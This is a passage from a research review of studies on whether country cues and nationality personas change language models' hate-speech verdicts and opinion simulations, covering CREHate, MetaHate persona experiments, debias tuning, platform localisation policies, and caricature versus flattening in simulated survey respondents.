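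Bui and colleagues then added "in" and a country's name to the questions for GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. They named the country associated with the meme's language, such as India for the Hindi version. GPT-4o became less accurate on the matching labels for all five countries, but none of the drops was statistically significant.

They also scored each set of verdicts against the other countries' labels. This allows only a rough comparison with cases where the named country and the annotators' country differ, because the meme's language changes along with the country. To reduce that problem, the table below compares changes from the no-country prompt in the same language. The columns for other countries are averages over four country names.

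| Labels | GPT-4o, matching country | GPT-4o, other countries | Qwen2-VL, matching country | Qwen2-VL, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.2 | −2.5 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| Germany | −2.0 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| Mexico | −2.8 | −2.3 | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| India | −2.7 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| China | −1.4 | −2.9 | −2.7 | −0.7 |
| Average | −2.0 | −2.4 | −1.4 | −1.2 |

GPT-4o lost an average of 2.0 points when the name matched the labels and 2.4 points when it didn't, a difference of about one meme in 300. Qwen2-VL did 0.2 points worse with the matching name than with the others. The gains for individual countries vary more, but with so few memes they are probably noise. Which countries benefit also differs between the two models. On Indian labels, GPT-4o did worse when the prompt named India than when it named other countries, while Qwen2-VL did better.

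GPT-4o's accuracy fell against every country's labels, whichever country the prompt named. This suggests that naming a country introduced errors on memes where most countries agree, since adopting one country's views at the expense of another's should have raised some of the scores. GPT-4o also still leaned towards American labels. When the prompt named India and the meme was in Hindi, it matched 67.8% of American labels and 61.2% of Indian ones.

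The country labels contain enough signal for a model to learn something specific to each country from about 200 examples, even though the country's name alone didn't elicit it. Bui and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller Qwen2-VL model, each on a different country's labels, and tested them on memes left out of training. For each country, the copy trained on its labels predicted them best. The average advantage over the other four copies, calculated in the same way as the matched-country gain, was 1.8 points.

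### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, so the published results can't isolate a single cause.

| | Lee and colleagues | Masud and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the country cue | Place of judgement or nationality persona, averaged | Place of posting | Place of judgement |
| Models given the cue | GPT-4 | Flan-T5-XXL, GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL |
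| Measure | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa and F1 (a score that balances missed posts against false alarms) | Accuracy |
| Definition of hate speech in the prompt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comparison with mismatched countries | Yes | No | Rough |
| Effect of the matching name compared with no country | −0.5 points on average | Higher agreement for all five countries with Flan-T5-XXL | −2.0 points for GPT-4o, −1.4 for Qwen2-VL |

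Most of the apparent conflict is in the last row, which gives the comparison with no country named. Where scores for mismatched countries exist, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL all did about as well with the wrong country as with the right one, so matching the country had almost no effect. Flan-T5-XXL's improvement could also come from mentioning any country, which may have helped that model and hurt the others.

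Differences in model accuracy could explain why the effect changed sign. Without a cue, Flan-T5-XXL matched about 68% of CREHate labels and GPT-4 about 78%. A less accurate model makes more errors that a change of cut-off could correct by chance. GPT-4 was already close to the 78.8% agreement between panels from different countries, so a change unrelated to local opinion was more likely to lower its accuracy.

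The definition may matter for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues and Bui and colleagues defined hate speech for their models, which partly set the threshold. Masud and colleagues gave no definition, so an extra sentence could more easily change how the model interpreted "hateful".

The choice of measure probably contributed less. Kappa can rise while accuracy stays the same, because it also depends on how many posts the model flags. If annotators call 45% of posts hateful and a model is right on 66%, kappa is 0.28 when the model flags 20% of the posts and 0.31 when it flags 45%. This could exaggerate a small improvement but wouldn't create a large one.

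The remaining difference, wording, is the hardest to assess because nobody has reported results for all the wordings on one model, scored separately against each country's labels. None of the three studies tried a group forecast. The mismatched comparison for Flan-T5-XXL should be much easier to get. Masud and colleagues already asked the model about the same posts with each country's name, so they would only need to score the model's existing answers against the other countries' labels.

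### The age of the models

The newest model these researchers tested with a country cue is more than two years old. Lee and colleagues used the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and Bui and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and a 2024 Qwen2-VL model. Flan-T5 dates from 2022. No one seems to have published a repeat of the matched and mismatched comparison on either dataset with a model from 2025 or 2026.

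Researchers have continued to use CREHate, but for different questions. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) tests how well GPT-5, without any training examples, predicts individual annotators' votes in a dataset that records eight background traits for each person. Individual votes are harder to predict than a country's majority label, and a score for predicting them wouldn't isolate the effect of nationality.

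*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) examines how personas affect hate speech detection. Its CREHate sample contains only the 365 posts that all five countries labelled hateful, so it can show whether a persona makes a model miss widely recognised hate, but not whether the persona matches one country better than another.

The closest evidence from newer work is about interpreting memes. *MemeBridge* (2026) instructed models to role-play as American or Chinese participants, and this changed the performance of every model tested. American and Chinese models behaved similarly. Recent models therefore still respond to a nationality persona, but a model can respond to one and may not improve its score. GPT-4 changed up to 8% of its verdicts on CREHate, yet naming the right country barely improved its score.

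Newer models may well know more about local slang and politics, and they may make better use of a country's name in a prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues' survey results give some reason to expect this, at least for group forecasts, which brought GPT-5.4 noticeably closer to real respondents. A repeat on CREHate would need to report results for each prompt wording separately and score every country's prompt against every country's labels. It would also need more posts or more annotators per post to detect a small gain.

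## Nationality personas scored against one shared set of labels

The studies in the previous section scored each country's prompt against that country's own annotators. Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026), in *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, used a single set of labels for every country because they wanted to know whether a model's verdict on a post changes when the prompt gives the model a nationality. They treated such changes as bias.

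### Five models and twelve countries

The posts come from MetaHate, a collection of more than 1.2 million English posts from 36 earlier hate speech datasets. Piot and colleagues kept the 24,132 posts that record the author's country. They tested on 4,826 of these and saved the rest for training. About 27% of the test posts are labeled hateful.

They tested Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral's Nemo, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 mini and a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. All five are open models from 2024 or 2025 with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's commercial assistants.

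The prompt began with "Adopt the identity of someone from" and a country's name. The instructions that followed were to stay "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity" and to answer True for hate speech or False for a neutral message. The prompt did not define hate speech.

Piot and colleagues chose twelve countries at random from those that rank in the bottom 25 for human rights or for LGBTQ+ legal equality, or whose laws require married women to obey their husbands. The twelve are Afghanistan, Belarus, Brunei, China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Nigeria, North Korea, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Uganda. This sample is reasonable for testing whether a country's bad reputation affects a model's verdicts, but it provides little evidence about personas from most other countries.

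Their main measure is macro F1. The F1 score for the label "hateful" is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Replacing TP with TN gives the F1 score for "harmless". Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, so it gives both labels equal weight even though harmless posts are much more common. With no country in the prompt, Llama's macro F1 is 0.743, the average of roughly 0.64 on hateful posts and roughly 0.85 on harmless posts.

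| Model | Macro F1, no country → persona | False negative rate, no country → persona | Harmless posts flagged (estimate), no country → persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.743 → 0.627 | 32% → 71% | 16% → 9% |
| Nemo | 0.806 → 0.751 | 17% → 31% | 16% → 16% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.608 → 0.561 | 54% → 75% | 24% → 19% |
| DeepSeek | 0.741 → 0.554 | 42% → 32% | 12% → 44% |
| Phi 4 mini | 0.664 → 0.596 | 8% → 6% | 40% → 51% |

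The last column is an estimate, not a published result. It assumes that 27% of the posts are hateful in both conditions. It also treats the paper's overall F1 score as accuracy, since the two are equal for a yes-or-no question when every answer is usable.

Macro F1 fell for all five models, but not always for the same reason. Llama and Gemma became more lenient. Llama flagged an estimated 30% or so of posts with no country in the prompt and about 14% with a persona. Its accuracy fell by only five points, to 74%, because it also wrongly flagged fewer inoffensive posts. However, a model that flagged nothing would have been 73% accurate.

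DeepSeek and Phi 4 became stricter. DeepSeek's false negative rate fell, but it began flagging nearly half of the harmless posts. Phi 4's false negative rate barely changed, but its accuracy fell by eight points, although Piot and colleagues describe the model as barely affected by the country.

Llama's change was mostly in its cut-off. By the formulas in the first section, its criterion c rose from about 0.3 to about 1. Its sensitivity d′ also seems to have fallen, from about 1.4 to about 0.8, but this is less certain because it depends heavily on the estimated 9% and because pooling personas with different cut-offs lowers d′. Nemo missed more hateful posts and flagged no fewer harmless ones, so it mainly became worse at telling the two apart.

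Language mattered much less than the persona. When Piot and colleagues translated the posts into each country's official language but left out the persona, Llama's false negative rate stayed at 32%. With both the persona and the translation, its macro F1 fell to 0.599. In that condition, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek each gave more than 7,000 unusable answers out of about 58,000.

### Results by country

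Piot and colleagues publish a full breakdown by country only for Llama. They removed unusable answers before scoring, so the number of hateful posts behind each rate varies. The last column gives that number, calculated from the published counts.

| Persona | False negative rate | Hateful posts with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 1,316 |
| Uganda | 62.0% | 1,314 |
| Nigeria | 62.1% | 1,316 |
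| China | 64.3% | 1,267 |
| Afghanistan | 66.7% | 1,287 |
| Belarus | 70.2% | 1,169 |
| Qatar | 72.5% | 1,238 |
| Nicaragua | 76.5% | 1,224 |
| Saudi Arabia | 77.5% | 1,090 |
| Brunei | 78.6% | 1,228 |
| Russia | 78.9% | 1,214 |
| Cuba | 79.8% | 1,117 |
| North Korea | 91.7% | 564 |

North Korea's rate is the least reliable, since Llama gave no usable answer on more than half of the hateful posts.

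Piot and colleagues also gave Llama American, British and Australian personas, but only for posts by authors from those countries. The false negative rates were 60% for the United States, 54% for Britain and 70% for Australia. The British rate is based on only 50 hateful posts and the Australian rate on 112.

The American persona also made Llama much more lenient. With it, Llama missed 554 of the 927 hateful posts by American authors (60%). With no persona, it missed 426 hateful posts in the entire test set. Even if all 426 were by Americans, the persona added 128 misses. The Ugandan and Nigerian personas, at 62%, were hardly more lenient than the American one.

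Much of the effect therefore seems to come from adopting any national identity rather than from a particular country's reputation. The country still matters, since the Cuban persona missed 18 points more than the Ugandan one on nearly the same posts. Nobody tested a persona without a country, such as "an ordinary person", which would show how much of the leniency comes from role-play alone.

The paper doesn't break down its results by the target of the abuse, so it can't show whether a Saudi persona makes a model miss abuse of women in particular, or a Ugandan persona abuse of gay people. Nemo missed 47% of hateful posts with an Australian persona, compared with 31% across all personas. Piot and colleagues suggest that it had learned about Australian prejudice against refugees and immigrants, but checking this would require knowing how many of the missed posts were about those groups.

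### What one answer key can't show

These results show that a nationality persona can greatly change a model's verdicts, but not whether people in the named countries would agree with the new verdicts. Piot and colleagues say they were trying to find out whether models repeat Western generalisations about these countries, not to match the countries' realities.

With one set of labels, a model can get a perfect score for every country only by giving the same answers for all of them. A persona that imitated local annotators perfectly would lose points wherever those annotators disagreed with the labels. In CREHate, for example, a perfect imitation of one country's annotators would match another country's labels only about 79% of the time. A lower score could therefore result from either prejudice or accurate imitation of local annotators.

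*Silicon sampling* uses models in place of survey respondents. Naming a country could move a model's answers towards attitudes measured in that country or towards what people say about it. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) separates these two effects, which requires data from the country.

The limited human evidence doesn't support such a large move towards tolerance. The Arab region was the strictest in D3CODE, yet Llama's Saudi and Qatari personas missed more than 70% of hateful posts. Chinese annotators were stricter than Americans in Multi³Hate but the most lenient of all in D3CODE. Those studies used different posts, and D3CODE's annotators rated offensiveness instead of hate, so the results don't establish how people in these countries would judge the MetaHate posts.

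The labels are also unreliable. Piot and colleagues read a sample of posts labelled hateful that their models still missed after the extra training described below, and considered 74% of the labels doubtful. One of these posts was "I hate racist people very much." The share of doubtful labels among Llama's original misses was probably lower, because the extra training had already corrected many of the models' clearer errors. Still, some of the model verdicts counted as failures in this study were surely right.

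Another problem is that the labels in MetaHate don't represent any one country's threshold, or a global one, because they come from 36 projects with different annotators and instructions. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues point out in *From Languages to Geographies* that researchers have traditionally built hate speech datasets by language, which hides differences between countries that share a language.

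A direct test would not cost much. People in Nigeria, for instance, could label a few hundred of the posts on which Llama's classification changed, and researchers could check whether the Nigerian persona matched those labels better than an American one did.

### Debias tuning

Piot and colleagues' remedy is debias tuning, extra training that teaches a model to give the same verdict with and without a country in the prompt. They adapted the method from work on gender bias.

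For each training post, the model answers once without a country and once with a persona. Let L be the usual training loss for the answer without a country, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Let L_c be the same quantity for the answer with a persona. The method averages them and sometimes adds a penalty:

average = (L + L_c) / 2

total loss = (1 + α) × average

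The penalty α is positive if the persona turns a right answer into a wrong one or if either answer is unusable, and zero otherwise. A persona that corrects a mistake therefore incurs no penalty, although it changes the verdict and the paper describes α as penalising inconsistent verdicts.

"Right" here means matching the shared label. Even without the penalty, the model learns to give that label under every persona. If people in Qatar disagree with the label on a post, the training treats their view as an error and removes it from the model's answers.

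Piot and colleagues trained Llama, Nemo and Phi 4 with personas from Afghanistan, Brunei, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. One version of each model saw only English posts and another also saw translations. These are the macro F1 scores on English posts, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Model | No country | Persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.743 | 0.627 | 0.116 |
| Llama, English training | 0.766 | 0.717 | 0.049 |
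| Llama, multilingual training | 0.777 | 0.732 | 0.044 |
| Nemo, original | 0.806 | 0.751 | 0.055 |
| Nemo, English training | 0.816 | 0.752 | 0.063 |
| Nemo, multilingual training | 0.791 | 0.726 | 0.064 |
| Phi 4, original | 0.664 | 0.596 | 0.068 |
| Phi 4, English training | 0.665 | 0.599 | 0.066 |
| Phi 4, multilingual training | 0.665 | 0.596 | 0.068 |

The training more than halved the gap for Llama, but the gap barely changed for Phi 4 and grew slightly for Nemo. The paper says that both versions of Nemo beat the original with a persona, but in its scores the multilingual version did worse.

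It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed to Llama's improvement, because Piot and colleagues didn't compare debias tuning with ordinary training on the same posts and personas. The contribution may have been small, since Llama also improved with no country in the prompt, as one would expect from any training on 19,306 labelled posts from the same source.

After English training, Llama's false negative rate fell from 67% to 33% for the Afghan persona and from 79% to 32% for the Bruneian one. It also fell from 62% to about 25% for Nigeria and Uganda, which were not in the training. But it remained at 66% for Cuba and Nicaragua and 68% for Russia. (The paper gives two different starting rates for each of these three countries.)

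Llama missed less hate overall after the training, but some countries ended up further apart. The difference between the Ugandan and Russian personas grew from about 17 points, using the rates in the table above, to about 43 points. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the result as more equitable.

The paper's significance tests only weakly support that description. They compare each persona with the British one, whose rate comes from 50 hateful posts. The paper marks the differences for six of the twelve countries as no longer significant, but three of those six have p-values below its threshold of 0.01.

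In the preprint, Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2025) acknowledge that the method "may reduce sensitivity to context-specific signals." This is a drawback only if the verdict should depend on the country.

### The case for one verdict everywhere

Moderation rules usually define hate speech by what a post does, such as attacking people for their religion or sex. Under such a rule, the nationality of the person asking is irrelevant. A post that calls for violence against women breaks the rule in both Riyadh and Rome, and a model that excuses it for a Saudi reader has misapplied the rule.

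This argument is especially strong for the countries that Piot and colleagues chose. If a model became more lenient wherever the law gives women or gay people few rights, it would protect them least where they most need it. The persona "someone from Saudi Arabia" also covers women and gay people there, and it doesn't represent their views if it is hostile towards them.

A country label can accurately reflect the majority's view and still contradict the view of the people a post attacks. Suppose a post attacks a minority that makes up 10% of a country, and all of its members find the post hateful, as do 40% of everyone else. Only 46% of the population finds it hateful, so the country label would be "harmless". A random panel of five people would have a 59% chance of including no one from the minority.

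International human rights law offers a standard that doesn't depend on national majorities. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, applies it to cases from every country. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the Board asked whether removing a Facebook comment met the conditions that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets for restricting speech. One condition is that the rule must be clear enough for people to adjust their behaviour, which a writer can't do if the verdict depends on who is asking.

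### The case for local verdicts

People who favour local verdicts can reply that a model with no country in its prompt isn't neutral. Some models match American labels best by default, as the previous section described. Training a model to keep its verdict the same everywhere could make that default permanent. *Seeing Hate Differently* similarly criticises single majority labels for hiding how people's backgrounds affect what they consider hateful.

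Some posts also mean different things in different places. The Oversight Board found that a slur for Black people was especially hateful and harmful in the South African context. A model that doesn't take the country into account could underestimate that harm, even if it applies the general rule well.

Forcing verdicts to be equal can therefore remove useful information. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* makes this point about the targets of abuse. A stereotype may be hateful about one group and meaningless about another, so a model that treats all group names as interchangeable will make mistakes. Treating countries as interchangeable could also lead to mistakes.

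Some researchers use personas to reduce bias instead of treating them as its source. Gajewska, Derbent and Chudziak (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, gave Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini the personas of annotators who either belonged to the targeted group or didn't. They conclude that such personas can help address bias in hate speech detection, but also report limitations. A persona from the targeted group is meant to reflect that group's judgment rather than a typical citizen's, and it could represent the views of the minority in the example above.

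The law is the clearest reason for a verdict to vary by country. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but lawful in the United States, so a platform may have to remove a post only in Germany. This supports giving the model the relevant law rather than a German identity, because people in Germany may find many lawful posts hateful.

Much of this dispute is about which question the model is answering. If a user asks whether people in Indonesia would find a joke offensive, a verdict that ignored Indonesia would be wrong. If a moderator asks whether a post breaks a fixed rule, the country matters only where it changes what the post means or which law applies. Neither argument supports Llama becoming much more lenient under every national identity without any evidence that people in those countries were more lenient.

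### Assistants that remember a user's country

Piot and colleagues were mainly concerned about cases where nobody asks the model to judge by local standards. Assistants such as ChatGPT can store facts about users, including their country, and add them to later conversations. Someone who once mentioned living in Qatar might then get a different answer about an abusive post, without knowing why.

Their experiment doesn't directly test how memory affects hate speech verdicts. An order to adopt an identity in "strict accordance" with its nature is much stronger than a stored note that the user lives in Qatar. Wedgwood and colleagues found that mentioning the user's country affected GPT-5.4 less than a persona did, so memory may also have a smaller effect on these verdicts.

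Research on other tasks gives some reason for concern, though. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that assistants with memory retrieve stored details, even completely irrelevant ones, and then rely on them too much. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding, and nearly all of those 11 scored worse.

A user's nationality can also change answers without making them more local. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested this with questions about international conflicts. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% of the answers shifted towards the user's country and 7% to 23% shifted away from it. Most of the other answers differed in no clear direction. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, had a significant net shift towards the user's side.

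Developers could check for such effects before release. *The Personalization Trap* recommends testing whether stored user profiles make a model more accurate for some groups than for others on tasks where the user's identity shouldn't matter. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests of whether an assistant answers a general question without bringing in what it knows about the user. A developer would first have to decide whether the user's identity should matter when judging hate speech.

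A model's answer to an ordinary question about a post probably should not depend on the user's country. The D3CODE ratings showed that country is a weak predictor of what a person finds offensive, and a user who wants the local view can ask for it.

### What developers and platforms do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, assigns each rule a level of authority, the lowest being "guideline". In products such as ChatGPT, personalisation and localisation must never override a rule above that level, except to comply with the law. A user's history can override a guideline without an explicit request. The protection against an unrequested change of verdict therefore depends on the level of any rule about judging hate speech.

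OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localisation may affect language or tone but not the "substance or balance of facts presented". It also says that local AI should reflect "cultural norms and values". Judging a post hateful involves both facts and values, so these statements don't settle whether that judgement may vary by country. The document is clearer that if ChatGPT leaves something out for legal reasons, it should tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

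These commitments aren't evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 *Model Spec* that its models didn't yet fully follow it. Other companies that build products on OpenAI's models can choose whether to apply the limit on localisation.

Meta has a more detailed system for local standards. It defines a slur the same way everywhere but keeps separate lists of slurs for each "market", a combination of countries and languages, instead of relying on a country's general level of tolerance. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), regional teams study how people use a word locally and collect at least 50 examples before policy staff decide whether to list it. Software then sends posts to reviewers by language and region.

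These lists can correct the ranking of posts, in the sense used in the first section. A moderator can use them to recognize a particular word as a serious insult in Kenya without becoming stricter or more lenient about everything else. Llama's personas mostly changed how strict the model was overall, without correcting its ranking.

Local lists can still be wrong. In January 2024 Meta listed "tugeges", a word from Kenya's Kikuyu language, for its Swahili markets, defining it as an insult to Kikuyu people's intelligence. Its software later removed a Facebook comment that used the word to mock supporters of the politician Rigathi Gachagua. Experts told the Oversight Board that Kenyans had come to use the word for people of any ethnicity who vote without thinking. Meta took the word off the list in July 2025 after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after it was posted.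 The Board formally overturned the removal that December, according to Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025).

Kenyan institutions didn't agree about the word either. The national cohesion commission warned in June 2024 that it "demeans and dehumanizes people", but left it off its list of hate speech terms. A Kenyan coalition on free expression didn't consider it hate speech. A model told to judge as "someone from Kenya" would have to choose between these views. Its answer could also be out of date, since the word's meaning had changed within a few years.

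In a 2022 case about Arabic slurs, the Oversight Board warned that Meta's slur lists would lack nuance unless Meta regularly consulted the minorities that the slurs target in each country. Consulting them would make the standard local without letting the national majority set it. The Board also asked Meta to explain how it makes its lists and to translate its internal guidance into the Arabic dialects that its moderators use. Meta agreed to publish an explanation but declined to translate the guidance, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*.

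Meta keeps legal differences separate from these lists. In its transparency reports for the European Union, Meta distinguishes posts it removed under its own standards from posts it restricted under local law. A single instruction telling a model to judge as a German would mix Meta's standards with German law.

No one seems to have published an audit of whether a deployed assistant changes its hate speech verdicts when a user's country is stored in its memory. The nearest work is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which tests GPT-5.1 and Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, on posts from several languages and countries. Those tests can show how well the systems detect hate speech from different places, but not how a stored country affects their verdicts. An audit of memory would have to submit the same posts from accounts that differ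 only in the stored country, and have people in those countries label the posts.

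## Evidence that country personas produce stereotypes

Llama became much more lenient under national personas, but nobody has asked people in those countries to judge the same posts. Most comparisons of national personas with real people use opinion surveys, for which human answers already exist. Some found that models exaggerate national differences, while others found that they understate them.

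### What counts as a caricature

A simulated group is a caricature if it exaggerates the traits associated with the real group. It is flattened if its answers vary less than real members' answers do. Either can happen without the other. For example, if every simulated Singaporean gave the verdict that most real Singaporeans give, the group would be flattened but not a caricature.

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to measure caricature in free text. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, the four things that define a simulation in their framework. They borrowed their definition from writing about drawn caricatures, which must individuate their subject, so that people can tell who it is, and also exaggerate. A drawing that distorts everything isn't a caricature, because nobody could recognise the person in it.

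The method uses two kinds of reference text, one in which an unspecified "person" writes about the topic and one in which the persona writes with no topic given. It measures individuation by training a classifier to distinguish the persona's text on the topic from the unspecified person's. An accuracy of 50% means the persona made no detectable difference, so its text can't be a caricature.

To measure exaggeration, they find the words that are significantly more common in one kind of reference text than in the other. From these words they build a scale that runs from the topic to the persona. If s is a text's average similarity to the persona end, then

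exaggeration = [s(persona on topic) − s(person on topic)] / [s(persona, no topic) − s(person on topic)]

A score of 0 means the persona sticks to the topic as closely as an unspecified person would. A score of 1 means it writes as if asked only about its identity. For example, when GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mainly about identity and activism.

In a 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 14 personas defined by race, gender, politics or age, but none defined by nationality. A classifier could recognise all 14. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific questions.

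The method compares the model with itself, so a high score doesn't prove that real members of the group would have written anything different. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. GPT-4's woman persona scored low, even though its posts included praise for a new vacuum cleaner. The method also needs whole passages of text, so it can't score one-word verdicts on posts. The definition is still useful for hate speech, but it requires a different way of measuring.

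### National differences that are too large

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, an early comparison with real people, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one Anthropic model 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's global polls. For six countries, they also asked "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", which asks the model to predict a group's answers rather than adopt a persona. Overall, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in the named country.

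On some questions, though, naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers well past that country's survey results. About 31% of Russians and 31% of Americans said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% with no country in the prompt and 73.9% with Russia in it. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. The model's explanation mentioned traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

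Durmus and colleagues picked this question to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often the model overshot. The model was also overconfident when the prompt named no country. It assigned about 1% probability to preferring a strong economy over a good democracy, which 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose. Naming Russia may therefore have changed which answer the model was overconfident about, without causing the overconfidence. The model is more than three years old, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

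Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured overshooting across whole surveys. For each question, they calculated how far each country's answers were from the average of all the countries, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that runs from 0 to 1. They did this for real and simulated respondents and divided one result by the other:

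score = average distance among simulated countries / average distance among real countries

At a score of 100%, the simulated countries differ from each other as much as the real ones do. Chae and colleagues call a higher score caricature and a lower one cultural flattening. Here "flattening" means losing differences between countries, whereas above it meant losing differences within them.

The study tested four open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 300 simulated people per country. The models answered six questions from the World Values Survey as people from six countries, and a 50-item personality test as people from three.

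| Persona | Score |
|---|---|
| "An average human being" born and living in the country | 184% to 501% |
| Short character sketch placed in the country | 44% to 99% |
| Detailed profile with job, personality, beliefs and habits | 14% to 59% |

The scores for the simplest persona come from asking the model 300 times for the average person's answer, so they are weaker evidence of caricature than they seem. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes to a question. A model that always gave each country's majority answer would be right about both majorities but would score more than 4,000%. The score doesn't separate exaggerated differences between countries from missing variety within them. As Chae and colleagues acknowledge, it also ignores direction, so two countries could swap answers without changing it.

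The detailed profiles would instead shrink national differences, whatever the model had learned about each country. Chae and colleagues drew each person's demographic traits and personality from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans had the same mix of occupations and personalities as simulated Germans.

Even so, these profiles usually came closest to each country's real answers. This can happen because national differences are small compared with the models' other errors. When Chae and colleagues replaced every country's real answers with the international average, the added error was 9% of a typical model's error on the values survey and 2% on the personality test. A persona can therefore improve a model's accuracy scores even when the model's answers barely differ between countries.

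Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reported exaggeration in newer commercial models. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on questions from the World Values Survey, giving each model a respondent's country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement. Their stereotyping index uses η², the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

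stereotyping index = η² among simulated people − η² among real people

When the models gave single answers, the median index was between 0.03 and 0.14, depending on the model. It was significantly above zero for between 22 and 31 of 32 combinations of a question and a group. (The paper describes all 32 as combinations of a question and a country, but it has only 16 questions.)

This index also rises when answers within each country become more alike. In the 60/40 example, country explains 4% of the variation among real people but 100% of it in a model that always gives the majority answer. The small sample may inflate the index further. Chen and colleagues used about 91 simulated respondents per question but calculated the human figure from the full survey. If those 91 came from all 63 countries in the survey, most countries would have only one or two. A model that ignored country would then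 have an expected η² of 62/90, or about 0.69, by chance.

Their American results are less susceptible to this problem because they involve fewer groups. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models.

### National differences that are too small

Other recent comparisons found that country personas change models' answers too little. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* used the European Social Survey. Giving the model the wrong country's name made its answers match the respondents' less closely, so the name carried some real information. But the model's country averages were too close together and all shifted in the same direction.

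Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. They compared the models' answers to two questionnaires about moral values with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. With no persona, all the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

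The prompts "You are from China" and "You are a Chinese national" had little effect. A persona that matched the respondents' nationality raised the models' similarity to them by 0.014 on one questionnaire, where similarity averaged 0.207, and by 0.038 on the other, where it averaged 0.430. If the Chinese personas had exaggerated Chinese values, they should have answered more like Chinese people than like Americans. On average they didn't, although a persona could still exaggerate on particular questions.

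A shift in a stereotypical direction is also weak evidence of stereotyping without a human comparison. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini moved towards economically right-wing and authoritarian positions when it played an American. Whether it moved too far depends on where real Americans fall on the same scale.

Some of these conflicts come from the choice of measure. For example, people in two countries might give average answers of 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale, with plenty of overlap. A model that answers 5 for everyone in one country and 6 for everyone in the other shrinks the gap between the averages from three points to one. But its two sets of answers don't overlap at all, so a measure that compares whole distributions would show a larger difference between the countries than really exists. Studies of averages and studies of distributions could therefore disagree about the same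 model.

### Less variety than among real people

The evidence for flattening is more consistent. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 participants. The personas covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, all living in the United States. For each identity and question, the researchers collected 100 free-text answers from people and 100 from each model.

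The models' answers were less varied than people's on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five possible positions. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, didn't solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began writing nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

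Wang and colleagues also tested for what they call misportrayal, where a persona sounds more like outsiders imitating a group than like the group itself. They asked some participants to answer as themselves and others to answer as a member of a different group, then compared both sets of answers with the models' answers. When asked what life is like for people with a given identity, the models often answered more like the outsiders, including in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for nonbinary people.

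Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. Internet text rarely records its author's identity, and a sentence that names a group may well come from an outsider. Models also learn to produce the most likely continuation, which favours a group's most common answer over its range of answers. The same argument should apply to countries, since foreigners write a lot of the training text about Nigerians or Russians. But Wang and colleagues didn't test nationality, and the models they used date from mid-2023.

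*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested six small open models with personas from 14 countries. Each persona also had an age, sex, social class, education level and marital status. The models answered 31 questions from the World Values Survey. The paper measured "alignment", which was how closely an answer matched those of the corresponding real respondents, and "diversity", which was how much answers differed between countries.

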